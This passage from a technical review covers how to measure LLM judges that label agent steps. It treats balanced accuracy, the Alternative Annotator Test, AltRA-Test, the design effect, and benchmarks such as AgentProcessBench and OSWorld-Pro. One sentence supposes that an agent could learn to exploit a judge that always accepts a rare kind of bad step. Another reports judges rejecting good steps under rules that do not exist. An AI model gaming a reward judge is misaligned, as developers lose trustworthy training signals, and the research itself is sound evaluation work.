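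Their argument for balanced accuracy starts from the common use of judges to compare how often different models misbehave. If $J$ is 1 minus the rate of wrongly accepted steps minus the rate of false alarms, the difference a judge measures between two models is $J$ times the true difference. If one agent errs on 10% of its steps and another on 20%, the strict judge would measure a gap of 6.7 percentage points and the lenient judge a gap of 4.9. Balanced accuracy is $(J+1)/2$, so it always ranks judges in the same order as $J$.

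Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for plain accuracy. But they drew the judges' error rates at random from 0 to 100%, so the simulation is weak evidence about choosing between two fairly good judges.

**Papers also differ on what "positive" means.** Fan and colleagues count a correct step as positive, so a false positive is a wrongly accepted step. Collot and colleagues and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* count a violation as positive, so a false positive is a false alarm. The choice also changes F1. The lenient judge's F1 is 0.97 if good steps are the positive class and 0.63 if bad steps are. For the judge that passes everything, the figures are 0.95 and 0. F1 scores from two papers are therefore not directly comparable unless both papers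 count the same label as positive.

### Finding the first error

Some uses of step labels depend on where a run first went wrong. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge and the expert mark the same step as the first error. A run in which neither finds an error counts as a match. Every run has equal weight, and being off by one step counts the same as being off by ten.

This measure can differ from step accuracy, as the refund run from the previous section shows. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are bad under the error-propagation rule. A judge that rejects only steps 3 and 4 matches six of the seven labels but gets the first error wrong. One that rejects only step 2 gets the first error right, even though it matches just five labels.

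### Matching the measure to the training use

When a developer selects runs for an agent to imitate, a wrongly accepted step enters the training data, while a false alarm only removes a good example. The rate of wrongly accepted steps therefore matters most if runs are plentiful. But false alarms add up over a long run. If the developer drops every run with a rejected step and the false alarms are independent, the strict judge would keep only 24% of flawless ten-step runs and the lenient judge 89%. The remaining runs would probably not be a random sample, since a judge is more likely to reject a valid step if it is unusual.

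Both kinds of mistake harm reinforcement learning. If every accepted step gets a reward of +1 and every rejected step gets −1, a good step gets on average $2J$ more than a bad one. This difference is 2 for a perfect judge, 1.33 for the strict judge, 0.98 for the lenient judge, and 0 for the judge that passes everything. Balanced accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure for rewards too, but it doesn't show whether the mistakes follow a pattern. If a judge always accepts one rare kind of bad step, an agent could learn to exploit that.

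If the developer uses rejected steps as negative examples, the most relevant measure is precision on bad steps, which changes with the share of steps that are bad. When 10% of steps are bad, 40% of the strict judge's rejections are correct. With the same two error rates, 74% would be correct on runs where 32% of steps are bad, roughly the share in AgentProcessBench. Developers should therefore measure precision on their own agent's runs. Macro-F1 or a separate F1 for each label is a better measure when the labels will be used to train a process reward model, which has to learn every label.

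First-error accuracy suits methods that cut a run just before its first mistake and train on the earlier steps, or that generate new continuations from that point.

An agent that proposes several actions and continues from the best one needs a judge that can rank options within the same task. A judge can do well overall without this ability, simply by telling easy tasks from hard ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a judge on choosing the best of four answers to the same prompt. The correlation between its scores and the answers' quality within a prompt was only 0.27, and its choices achieved 21% of the possible improvement. Achieving half of that improvement would require a correlation of about 0.42.

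### Why agreement between people is the yardstick

Experts don't fully agree with each other, so it is rarely fair to expect a model to agree fully with them. A model that matches an expert on 80% of steps is doing well if a second expert would also match on 80%, but poorly if a second expert would match on 95%. Researchers therefore have two people independently label at least part of the data.

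Comparing a judge with human experts is fair only if both are scored against the same reference. Suppose there are two possible labels, and that two experts and a judge are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The experts agree with each other on 82% of steps (0.9² + 0.1²), and the judge agrees with each of them equally often. But papers often compare the judge with the label the experts settled on after discussion. If that label is always right, the judge scores 90% and appears to be eight points better than the experts, although it is exactly as accurate as each of them.

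A judge may also match the agreement rate between human reviewers even when the judge and the reviewers are all wrong. Two reviewers who don't know that the shop requires confirmation will both accept a refund issued without it. A judge that lacks the same information will agree with them, and will score higher on agreement than a judge that correctly flags the violation.

A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that its labels are accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge of customer-service runs repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but passed at least 10 of the 11 cases in which the agent had committed to an action too early.

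### The Alternative Annotator Test

Even a fair comparison leaves open how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no accepted threshold for measures such as F1, and propose a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same randomly chosen items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the model labels them too.
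2. The researcher leaves one person out. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people chose the model's label and what share chose the left-out person's label.
3. Across all items, $a_{\text{model}}$ is the share on which the model matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does. Similarly, $a_{\text{person}}$ is the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
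4. A paired t-test determines whether $a_{\text{model}}$ is significantly greater than $a_{\text{person}}-\varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for other trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, corrects for the number of tests, and counts how many people the model beat. It passes if it beat at least half.

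Leaving one person out lets the model and that person be measured against the same reference, which is the labels of the remaining people.

Suppose three experts label 100 steps and the researcher leaves out the first. The model and this expert tie on 80 steps, the model is closer to the others on 8, and the expert is closer on 12. Then $a_{\text{model}}$ is 0.88 and $a_{\text{person}}$ is 0.92. The test statistic is

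$$t=\frac{\bar d-\varepsilon}{s/\sqrt n}=\frac{0.04-0.20}{0.448/\sqrt{100}}\approx-3.6$$

where $\bar d$ is $a_{\text{person}}-a_{\text{model}}$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences on single steps, and $n$ is the number of steps. This is a clear win for the model, even though the expert was closer to the others more often. With an allowance of 0.1, $t$ would be −1.3 and the model would not win.

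Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets and found that above 0.3 nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, while below 0.05 almost none did. They suggest the largest allowance when the human annotators are experts, because experts cost the most. For step labels that serve as rewards, a developer could reasonably argue for a smaller allowance, and Calderon and colleagues accept that the consequences of annotation mistakes are a valid reason to choose a different value.

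**Ties bring back the base-rate problem.** Suppose three experts agree that 90 steps are good and 10 are bad, and the judge that passes everything labels the same steps. The judge ties with each expert on the 90 good steps and loses on the 10 bad ones, so $a_{\text{model}}$ is 0.9 and $a_{\text{person}}$ is 1. With the allowance for experts, $t$ is −3.3, so the judge beats all three experts despite finding no errors.

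Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and offer a correction that weights each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. The 10 bad steps together then count as much as the 90 good ones, $a_{\text{model}}$ falls to 0.5, and the judge fails the test. Most steps in many agent datasets are good, so anyone who uses the test on step labels should apply this correction.

Weak human annotators make the test easier for a model to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other. If only one expert is available, they suggest recruiting non-experts and testing whether the model's labels or the non-experts' labels are closer to the expert's. This comparison helps a developer decide who should label the remaining data, but it doesn't show that the model could replace a second expert.

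### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to label many of the same items. This is hard to arrange for long agent runs, because each annotator may have time for only a few. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test in which different people can label different items. Each item still needs at least three human labels, but the researcher doesn't have to know who gave them.

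The test uses a bootstrap, which means that it repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing data to see how much a result varies. In each round, the program draws as many items as the dataset contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then picks three human labels for each item and makes a copy of the set in which the model's label replaces one of the three. For both sets it calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of annotators. If $R_h$ is the alpha of the human set and $R_m$ that of the mixed set, the program records

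$$(R_m-R_h)+c\,(1-R_h)$$

with $c=0.1$ by default. The model passes if this number is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

The allowance is a tenth of the disagreement among the people. If their alpha is 0.77, the mixed set's alpha may be up to 0.023 lower, and if it is 0.40, up to 0.06 lower. When people barely agree, the allowance becomes too generous. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that labelled at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. In the example with three unanimous experts, the judge that labels everything a pass fails this test, because the experts' alpha is 1, which leaves no allowance, and the judge's labels lower it.

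In simulations with 200 items and known correct labels, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the people passed the test, and fewer than 5% of the less accurate models did. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate models still passed. There is less evidence from real data because correct labels are rarely available. Omar and colleagues had correct labels for one set of images, on which the people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least this accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

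They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With prompts that made the model reason before answering, 71 of 201 pairs of model and dataset passed. The number rose to 95 when each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, but this also gave each model several chances to pass by luck. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on the Loneliness dataset, where human agreement was highest at 0.90. None of the 20 datasets consists of agent steps, so a developer would have to run the test separately on each kind of agent task.

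Most existing step labels don't meet either test's requirements. For instance, both tests require three independent annotators, but AgentProcessBench has two per run. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human annotators. Both also assume that items are independent, which is reasonable for restaurant reviews but not for the steps of an agent run.

### Steps in one run are not independent

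If a judge misunderstands the task, it will probably mislabel several steps of the same run. The error-propagation rule strengthens this effect, so a hundred steps from one run contain less information about the judge than a hundred steps from a hundred runs.

The design effect, a standard correction from survey statistics, estimates how much less:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

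Here $m$ is the average number of steps per run, $n$ is the total number of steps, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent steps that would give the same information. $\rho$ is the correlation between steps of the same run in whether the judge and the expert agree. If $\rho$ is 0, every step counts as an independent observation, and if it is 1, each run counts as a single observation.

AgentProcessBench has 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs, an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation within its runs, $\rho$, is unknown. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7.5 × 0.3 ≈ 3.25, so the 8,509 steps are equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones. The 95% margin of error for an agreement of 89.1% then grows from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. The effective number of steps would be about 4,900 with a $\rho$ of 0.1 and about 1,500 with a $\rho$ of 0.6. The true effective numbers are somewhat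 smaller because runs vary in length and the formula uses the average.

Runs of the same task also resemble each other. AgentProcessBench has five runs for each of its 200 tasks, or about 43 steps per task. Even a correlation of 0.1 among all the steps of a task would reduce the dataset to the equivalent of about 1,650 independent steps. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* has 24 runs per task, so it resamples whole tasks to estimate uncertainty.

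A researcher who has the data doesn't need to guess $\rho$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that takes the correlation from the results themselves. For step labels and a large sample, it comes to about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{r}\left(k_r-m_r\,p\right)^2}$$

Here $m_r$ is the number of steps in run $r$, $k_r$ is the number of those steps where the judge and the expert agree, and $p$ is the overall agreement. If $p$ is 80%, a ten-step run with eight matching labels adds nothing to the sum, while a ten-step run with no matching labels adds 64. The standard error is therefore larger when the judge's mistakes are concentrated in a few runs.

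For measures such as kappa and macro-F1, a bootstrap over whole runs is easier. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses one to estimate error margins for several methods of detecting bad steps. AltRA-Test would also suit agent steps if its program drew whole runs instead of single steps in each round. It also helps to compare judges on the same draw, as *trajectory-judge* does. A run that is hard for one judge is often hard for the others, so the difference between two judges usually varies less than their separate scores.

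The design effect also shows why repeated ratings from the same judge add little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times, and ratings of the same item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand ratings would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

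## Comparisons with human labels on each step

Early comparisons of judges with experts covered whole agent runs. AgentRewardBench (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains expert labels for 1,302 runs by four agents on five sets of web tasks. Judges had to decide whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it got stuck repeating itself. According to Rosset and colleagues, no judge had a precision above 70%, so experts considered at least 30% of the runs that each judge called successful to be failures. The experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time.

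Some of these expert labels look wrong too. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 randomly chosen runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes, and the expert considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a mobile screenshot. The sample is small, so the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The expert also followed Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines on what counts as success. If 27% of the success labels are wrong, the judges were probably less precise than they seemed. A measured precision of 70% would fall to about 51% if the judge accepted mislabelled runs as often as correctly labelled successes.

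Comparisons on single steps followed in 2026. Two large datasets, AgentProcessBench and OSWorld-Pro, apply the labelling schemes described earlier to thousands of steps.

### AgentProcessBench

Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of the benchmarks HotpotQA, GAIA, τ²-bench and BFCL. BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly over several turns. Five agents attempted every task: two open Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. The annotators had computer science degrees and at least a year's experience with language models, and had to pass a test before starting. Two annotators labelled each run independently, then settled their differences through discussion.

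The annotators could see suggestions from three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, whereas the annotators matched each other on 89.1%. Fan and colleagues take the low match as a sign that the annotators judged the steps independently. If the suggestions had any effect, they probably made the human labels more like the models', so the true gap may be larger.

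Fan and colleagues then tested 20 judges with the same prompt. Google's Gemini 3 Flash in its reasoning mode did best, matching human labels on 81.6% of steps and 65.8% of first errors. The annotators hadn't seen its labels, so its lead can hardly come from having influenced theirs. All 20 judges date from early 2026 or before, so current models would probably do better.

The table compares three of these judges with one that labels every step correct. The first row is calculated from the published shares of correct steps.

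| Steps matched | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-bench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 53% | 38% | 77% | 66% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 70.0% | 53.1% | 73.2% | 71.8% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 72.3% | 70.9% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 75.8% | 79.7% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 81.6% |

Gemini's accuracy is similar on all four benchmarks, but its lead over a judge that accepts every step varies. On GAIA, where most steps are not correct, Gemini scores 42 points more than the accept-everything judge. On BFCL it scores only 5 points more, and just three of the 20 judges beat the accept-everything judge. Over all steps, eight judges fall below the 63% baseline, all of them open models with up to 70 billion parameters. These eight may still find some of the errors, but it is hard to tell from their accuracy whether they do.

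Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two judges, Gemini and Qwen3-30B (the best open model), and found that both labelled too many steps correct (+1), Qwen more often than Gemini. Judges tend to miss small factual errors and broken rules in long texts, as well as agents that repeat a failed action unchanged. The error-propagation rule probably makes this worse, because a judge that misses one mistake will also accept the later steps that depend on it. Judges also sometimes reject a good step because they apply a rule too strictly or apply one that doesn't exist.

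Neutral steps are even harder, and judges mostly label them as correct. Fan and colleagues explain that the value of such a step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent uses or ignores a document it found. A judge that follows their rule against hindsight therefore has to guess. People face the same difficulty, although they have the official solution to help them. But neutral steps make up only about 5% of the dataset, so they can account for at most about 5 of the 18 points that Gemini loses, and most of its mistakes are on steps that people labelled correct or wrong.

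For 19 of the 20 judges, finding the first error is harder than labelling steps. A judge that is good at one is usually good at the other (correlation 0.90), but to find the first error it must also raise no false alarms earlier in the run. Long runs give it more chances to fail. On the longest quarter of runs in each benchmark, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points.

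The gap between the best judge and people depends on which human figure is used. The 89.1% comes from annotators who had seen the same suggestions. The group that relabelled 100 runs without suggestions matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, 2.5 points above Gemini's score. At the average run length, 100 runs contain about 850 steps. If the steps of a run are correlated at 0.3, as in the earlier example, the margin of error on the 84.1% is about 4 points. That is larger than the 2.5-point gap, so the data can't show whether Gemini is worse than a person who works without suggestions, though they do show that most of the other judges are.

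### OSWorld-Pro

AgentProcessBench covers only text. Wang and colleagues collected 67,264 labels for OSWorld-Pro, four for each of about 16,800 steps across 305 computer tasks. The tasks contain 2,814 subgoals in total, and the agent usually has to complete one before it can start the next.

The labelling procedure kept annotators and reviewers from relying on the same suggestions. None of the 25 could use language models, and a reviewer labelled the whole run before seeing the annotator's labels. If the two differed on more than 5% of steps, the annotator had to rework the task. Annotators and reviewers agreed closely, with kappas of 0.987 for the targeted subgoal, 0.847 for feasibility, 0.869 for progress and 0.940 for completion. These figures are slightly too high if the annotators' labels include later corrections.

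Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could accept a whole run in one request, so the comparison covers a single model family. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the largest version, Sol, and the smallest, Luna.

| | People | Sol, most reasoning | Sol, no reasoning | Luna, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 98.4 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Whether it is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 | 67.5 | 58.9 |
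| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 52.8 |
| Whether it completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 | 67.8 | 93.3 |

Sol comes close to people on the targeted subgoal and on completion, but not on feasibility or progress. Luna, a smaller model, shows the same pattern more strongly. It nearly matches Sol on two questions but is 22 points behind on progress. Luna costs about $15 for all 305 tasks, compared with $250 for Sol.

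The judge answers four questions about each step, on its target, feasibility, progress and completion, and Wang and colleagues score each answer only if all the earlier ones were right. Suppose an agent clicks "New Slide" to add a slide, but the judge labels the target as the next subgoal, changing the slide's title. The judge gets no credit for the target, and Wang and colleagues ignore its other three answers.

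This is sensible, since an answer about the wrong subgoal is of little use, but it inflates the completion score. If Sol is right about feasibility on 86% of steps, as estimated below, and about progress on roughly three quarters of those, its 94.3 for completion covers less than two thirds of all steps, and probably the easier ones. Each judge is also scored on a different set of steps, so small differences between judges on the later questions mean little.

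**More reasoning made the feasibility judgements worse.** People considered the targeted subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases. Sol did so in 9.7% of cases without reasoning and in only 5.1% with the most reasoning. These percentages and the macro-F1 scores are enough for a rough estimate of how many infeasible cases it found. If *x* is the percentage of cases that both Sol and people call infeasible, they both call 79.6 + *x* percent feasible, and

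$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{2x}{15.3+5.1}+\frac{2(79.6+x)}{84.7+94.9}\right]=0.619$$

With the most reasoning, Sol finds about a fifth of the infeasible cases (about 3.2 of 15.3 percentage points), compared with about a third without reasoning. It agrees with people about 86% of the time in both settings, hardly better than the 84.7% it would get by always answering "feasible". The estimate is approximate because the percentages may cover some steps that the scores leave out.

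Wang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning leads the model to overestimate what is feasible, but they don't show why. One plausible explanation is that a model that thinks for longer can imagine more ways for the agent to succeed. For example, it might imagine that a menu option that seems to be missing is in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. The effect also appears in the middle-sized model, Terra, but not clearly in Luna.

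The human annotators had better instructions than the judge, which may explain much of the gap. Under their guidelines, a subgoal is infeasible if a software fault, a missing file or another limitation of the environment blocks it, and creating a substitute file doesn't normally make it feasible. The judge's prompt, as printed in the paper, contains no such definitions, only the question of whether the subgoal is "feasible, being progressed towards, and completed". Suppose an agent can't find the spreadsheet it has to edit and creates a new one with the same name. An annotator who follows the guidelines would call the subgoal infeasible, but a judge without them could reasonably call it feasible.

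The same is true of progress. The guidelines count a step as progress only if it makes a visible change, and without that rule a judge may well credit an agent for checking earlier work. Some steps would be hard to label even with the full guidelines. Wang and colleagues mention one that adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, and a judge could reasonably label it either way.

Mistakes about feasibility also come in long runs. Annotators found that agents attempted 56 infeasible subgoals, about 2% of the total, and spent an average of 18.8 steps on each. One wrong belief about the computer can therefore produce about 19 wrong labels. The feasibility score contains much less independent evidence than 16,800 independent labels would, but a gap of 30 points is too large to be due to chance in a few tasks.

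These weaknesses matter little for measuring how far an agent got. Wang and colleagues count a subgoal as completed if any step completes it, and by this measure, Sol matches people on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for an independent reviewer. The weaknesses matter much more for training, because a developer who wants to reward useful steps needs the progress label, on which even the best judge is 19 points behind people.

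### CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to test the Universal Verifier, whose process label covers a whole run instead of single steps. The label is still useful here because it requires judging the agent's conduct as well as the result.

Two external annotators labelled each of 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. They saw the task, the run and the verifier's rubric without scores, and judged both process and outcome before seeing the verifier's verdict. The verifier's process labels agreed with the combined human labels with a kappa of 0.43. The annotators agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.45 when they answered yes or no, and 0.36 when Rosset and colleagues converted their rubric scores into a pass or fail at 0.8. Agreement was also similar on the unconverted scores, with a correlation of 0.61 between the verifier and people and 0.62 between two people.

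On process, the verifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. At the threshold of 0.8, two annotators agreed on 68.9% of runs. If they are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each is right on only about 81% of runs (0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69), so a judge can match a person and still be wrong on about one run in five. The annotators also scored runs using the verifier's own rubric, so the comparison doesn't test whether the rubric left out something important.

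The sample is too small to establish parity in any case. With 74% agreement between verifier and people, and about 54% expected by chance, the standard error of the kappa is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}}{1-p_e}=\frac{\sqrt{0.74\times0.26/106}}{1-0.54}\approx0.09$$

The true value could therefore lie anywhere between about 0.25 and 0.61. That range is consistent with the verifier being either clearly worse or clearly better than people.

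The blind comparison is less favourable to the verifier on outcomes. The verifier's kappa with people was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two people, and it rejected 62% of the runs that people considered successful. Rosset and colleagues' headline outcome figure of 0.58 uses labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict.

Rosset and colleagues also tested whether older judges only needed a newer model. WebVoyager's judge uses the screenshots and the agent's final answer, WebJudge uses selected screenshots and the list of actions, and neither uses a rubric. With GPT-5.2 in place of o4-mini, WebJudge wrongly accepted fewer runs but rejected more good ones, and its process kappa fell slightly on both of the team's datasets. The process kappa of WebVoyager's judge rose, as this table for the team's 140 internally labelled runs shows.

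| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Changing the model adds 0.17 to 0.19 and changing the design adds about 0.26, so both matter. Rosset and colleagues call the improvement from the newer model modest and attribute the verifier's advantage to its design. But they developed the verifier on these same 140 runs, which probably exaggerates that advantage. On the external runs, WebVoyager's judge rose from 0.22 to 0.40 with GPT-5.2, close to the verifier's 0.43. As with WebJudge, the newer model changed the kind of mistakes the judge made. On the internal runs, the judge's rate of wrongly accepted runs fell from 52% to 10%, while its false alarms rose from 31% to 49%.

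### Smaller checks of other labels

Many researchers use a model to label a large set of runs and compare a small part of its labels with human ones. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, had the open model GPT-OSS-120B label 947,383 steps by what the agent was doing, such as planning, retrieving information or reflecting. The labels come from a list of 46 specific actions in ten groups. A step can have several labels, none of which indicates whether the step was good.

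To check the model's labels, one person annotated 56 steps from eight runs. The person and the model agreed on about 77% of the 560 decisions on whether a step belonged to a group, but chance would produce about 67% agreement, so kappa was only 0.30. The F1 score for the specific actions was also 0.30. Some of the disagreement seems to come from interpreting the groups differently. The person found memory use in 13 steps and planning in 11, while the model found memory use in none and planning in 22. A comparison with only one annotator cannot show whether the model is weak or the groups are too vague for people to apply consistently.

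*LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026) provides a more informative comparison, again of whole runs. It used GPT-5.6-Sol to find failures of control in desktop agents, such as repeating useless actions, misjudging progress or stopping too early. Two researchers labelled 185 runs independently under the same instructions, without knowing which agent had produced each run. They agreed on whether a run contained any such failure in 87.6% of cases (kappa 0.751). The model's kappa was 0.632 with one researcher and 0.637 with the other.

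This design is fairer than most because it compares the model with each person separately instead of with an agreed label. The model does somewhat worse than a second researcher. However, the label is coarse, since a judge can be right that a run contains a failure but wrong about what kind it is or where it happened.

A model can also use a map of an app to label an agent's steps. For *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the apps in GraceBench, a benchmark of phone apps, by recording each app's screens and the actions that lead from one to another. The ten maps contain 2,909 screens. A model then watches a short video of each step, finds the screens before and after it on the map, and chooses one of four labels. A step is "on path" if it follows a valid route to the goal, "stagnation" if nothing meaningful changes, "deviation" if it leaves the valid routes, and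 "recovery" if it returns to one.

The map replaces a vague question about whether a step was useful with a narrower one about where it led. If the map lacks a valid route, a reasonable step might wrongly count as a deviation. Zhang and colleagues had human experts check a 10% sample without seeing the model's labels, and fixed the sampling plan in advance to protect against choosing a favorable sample. The experts' checks don't correct the other 90% of labels.

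### Why the results differ

| | What the model judged | Sample | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Step correct, neutral or wrong | 1,000 runs | 81.6% (best judge) | 89.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Subgoal the step targets | 305 runs | Macro-F1 97.0 | Macro-F1 98.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Progress towards the subgoal | 305 runs | Macro-F1 74.7 | Macro-F1 94.1 |
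| Rosset and colleagues | Process of the whole run | 106 runs | Kappa 0.43 | Kappa 0.36–0.45 |
| Li and colleagues | Any control failure in the run | 185 runs | Kappa 0.63–0.64 | Kappa 0.75 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Kind of behaviour in the step | 56 steps | Kappa 0.30 | No figure |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. They also differ in several other ways at once, so comparisons within a single study give the best evidence of what causes the differences in their results.

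OSWorld-Pro provides the clearest evidence that agreement depends on the question, since the score varies from 61.9 to 97.0 with the same model, runs and annotators. Naming the subgoal is easy partly because the prompt allows only the current subgoal or the next one in the list, whereas assessing feasibility requires judging what the computer would still allow. But the definitions missing from the judge's prompt probably affect feasibility and progress more than the other two questions, so the effects of the question's difficulty and the quality of the instructions are hard to separate. Rerunning the judge with the annotators' guidelines in its prompt would show how much each contributes.

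There is some direct evidence that instructions and rubrics matter. When Rosset and colleagues gave six other models a rubric written by GPT-5.2 instead of their own, the process kappa rose for five of them, by 0.045 on average across all six. The gain is small and was measured on 140 runs, but it comes from the rubric alone. Fan and colleagues trained a judge on the human labels for 800 runs, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The judge may have improved partly by learning how the annotators applied their rules and partly by becoming familiar with the tasks, since each task has five runs and some of these could be in both the training and test sets. ClawTrack, which uses task-specific rubrics, reports a kappa of 0.851, but none of these comparisons tests a judge with and without such rubrics on the same steps.

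The choice of model has a large effect, up to a point. With the single prompt that Fan and colleagues used, accuracy ranged from 35.3% for a small Llama model to 81.6% for Gemini. With the Universal Verifier and a fixed rubric, the process kappa rose from 0.43 with GPT-4o to 0.60 with GPT-5, but three later models scored 0.60 to 0.62. The later models may have been no better at the task, or inconsistencies in the human labels may have left little room for improvement. Reasoning usually helps, but GPT-5.2's chat version beat its reasoning version by 3.8 points on AgentProcessBench, mainly because of the tool-calling and customer-service tasks.

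The effect of the evidence shown to the judge is harder to isolate. Fan and colleagues gave official solutions to people but not to the judges, GraceBench adds a map and video together, and the Universal Verifier changes many other things besides the selection of screenshots. WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge see different evidence, but their prompts also differ. With GPT-5.2 as the model for both, WebVoyager's judge has a process kappa of 0.34 on the 140 internal runs and 0.40 on the 106 external runs, compared with 0.30 and 0.32 for WebJudge. These differences are too small to be conclusive with samples of this size.

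Small samples limit several of the other comparisons. Eight runs are too few to tell a poor annotator model from an unlucky selection of runs. The gap of 0.12 between the model and the researchers in Li and colleagues' study is only about one and a half times its standard error if we treat the two kappas as independent, so it is probably real but far from certain. But chance can't explain the gaps on feasibility and progress in OSWorld-Pro, or those between most of Fan and colleagues' judges and their annotators.

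## Finding the step that caused a failure

A developer who wants to repair an agent often needs a label only for the step that caused the run to fail. Finding that step differs from judging whether each step was good, and from finding the first error, which AgentProcessBench scores. An agent can make several mistakes in a run and recover from some of them. To call one of them the cause, an annotator has to judge that the run would have succeeded without it.

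Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this judgement the definition that most later work uses. A step is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would have turned failure into success. Several steps may qualify, so the earliest one counts:

$$t^*=\min\{t:\ Z(\tau)=1\ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the original run, $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with step *t* corrected, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The steps before *t* stay the same, and the later ones are adjusted "to ensure correctness".

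That last condition is a problem. If everything after the correction goes right, correcting the first mistake makes any failed run succeed, even if the agent soon fixed that mistake itself. If the real agent continues from the correction, it may make a second, unrelated mistake and fail anyway, so no single correction is enough. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistake, a choice they admit is sometimes subjective.

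### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The tasks come from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of web research questions. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs, which have up to 130 steps each, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer and other agents.

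Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per run. Each first labelled a third of the runs, naming the agent and step that caused the failure, and was unsure about 15% to 30% of those runs. The experts settled the uncertain labels through discussion and then checked each other's work. Because only one expert labelled each run at first, the dataset can't show how often two experts would independently choose the same step.

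Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways for a model to search a run:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

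The table gives the share of runs in which GPT-4o named exactly the right step, with and without the right answer to the task.

| Step accuracy | Short runs, answer given | Short runs, no answer | Long runs, answer given | Long runs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
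| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

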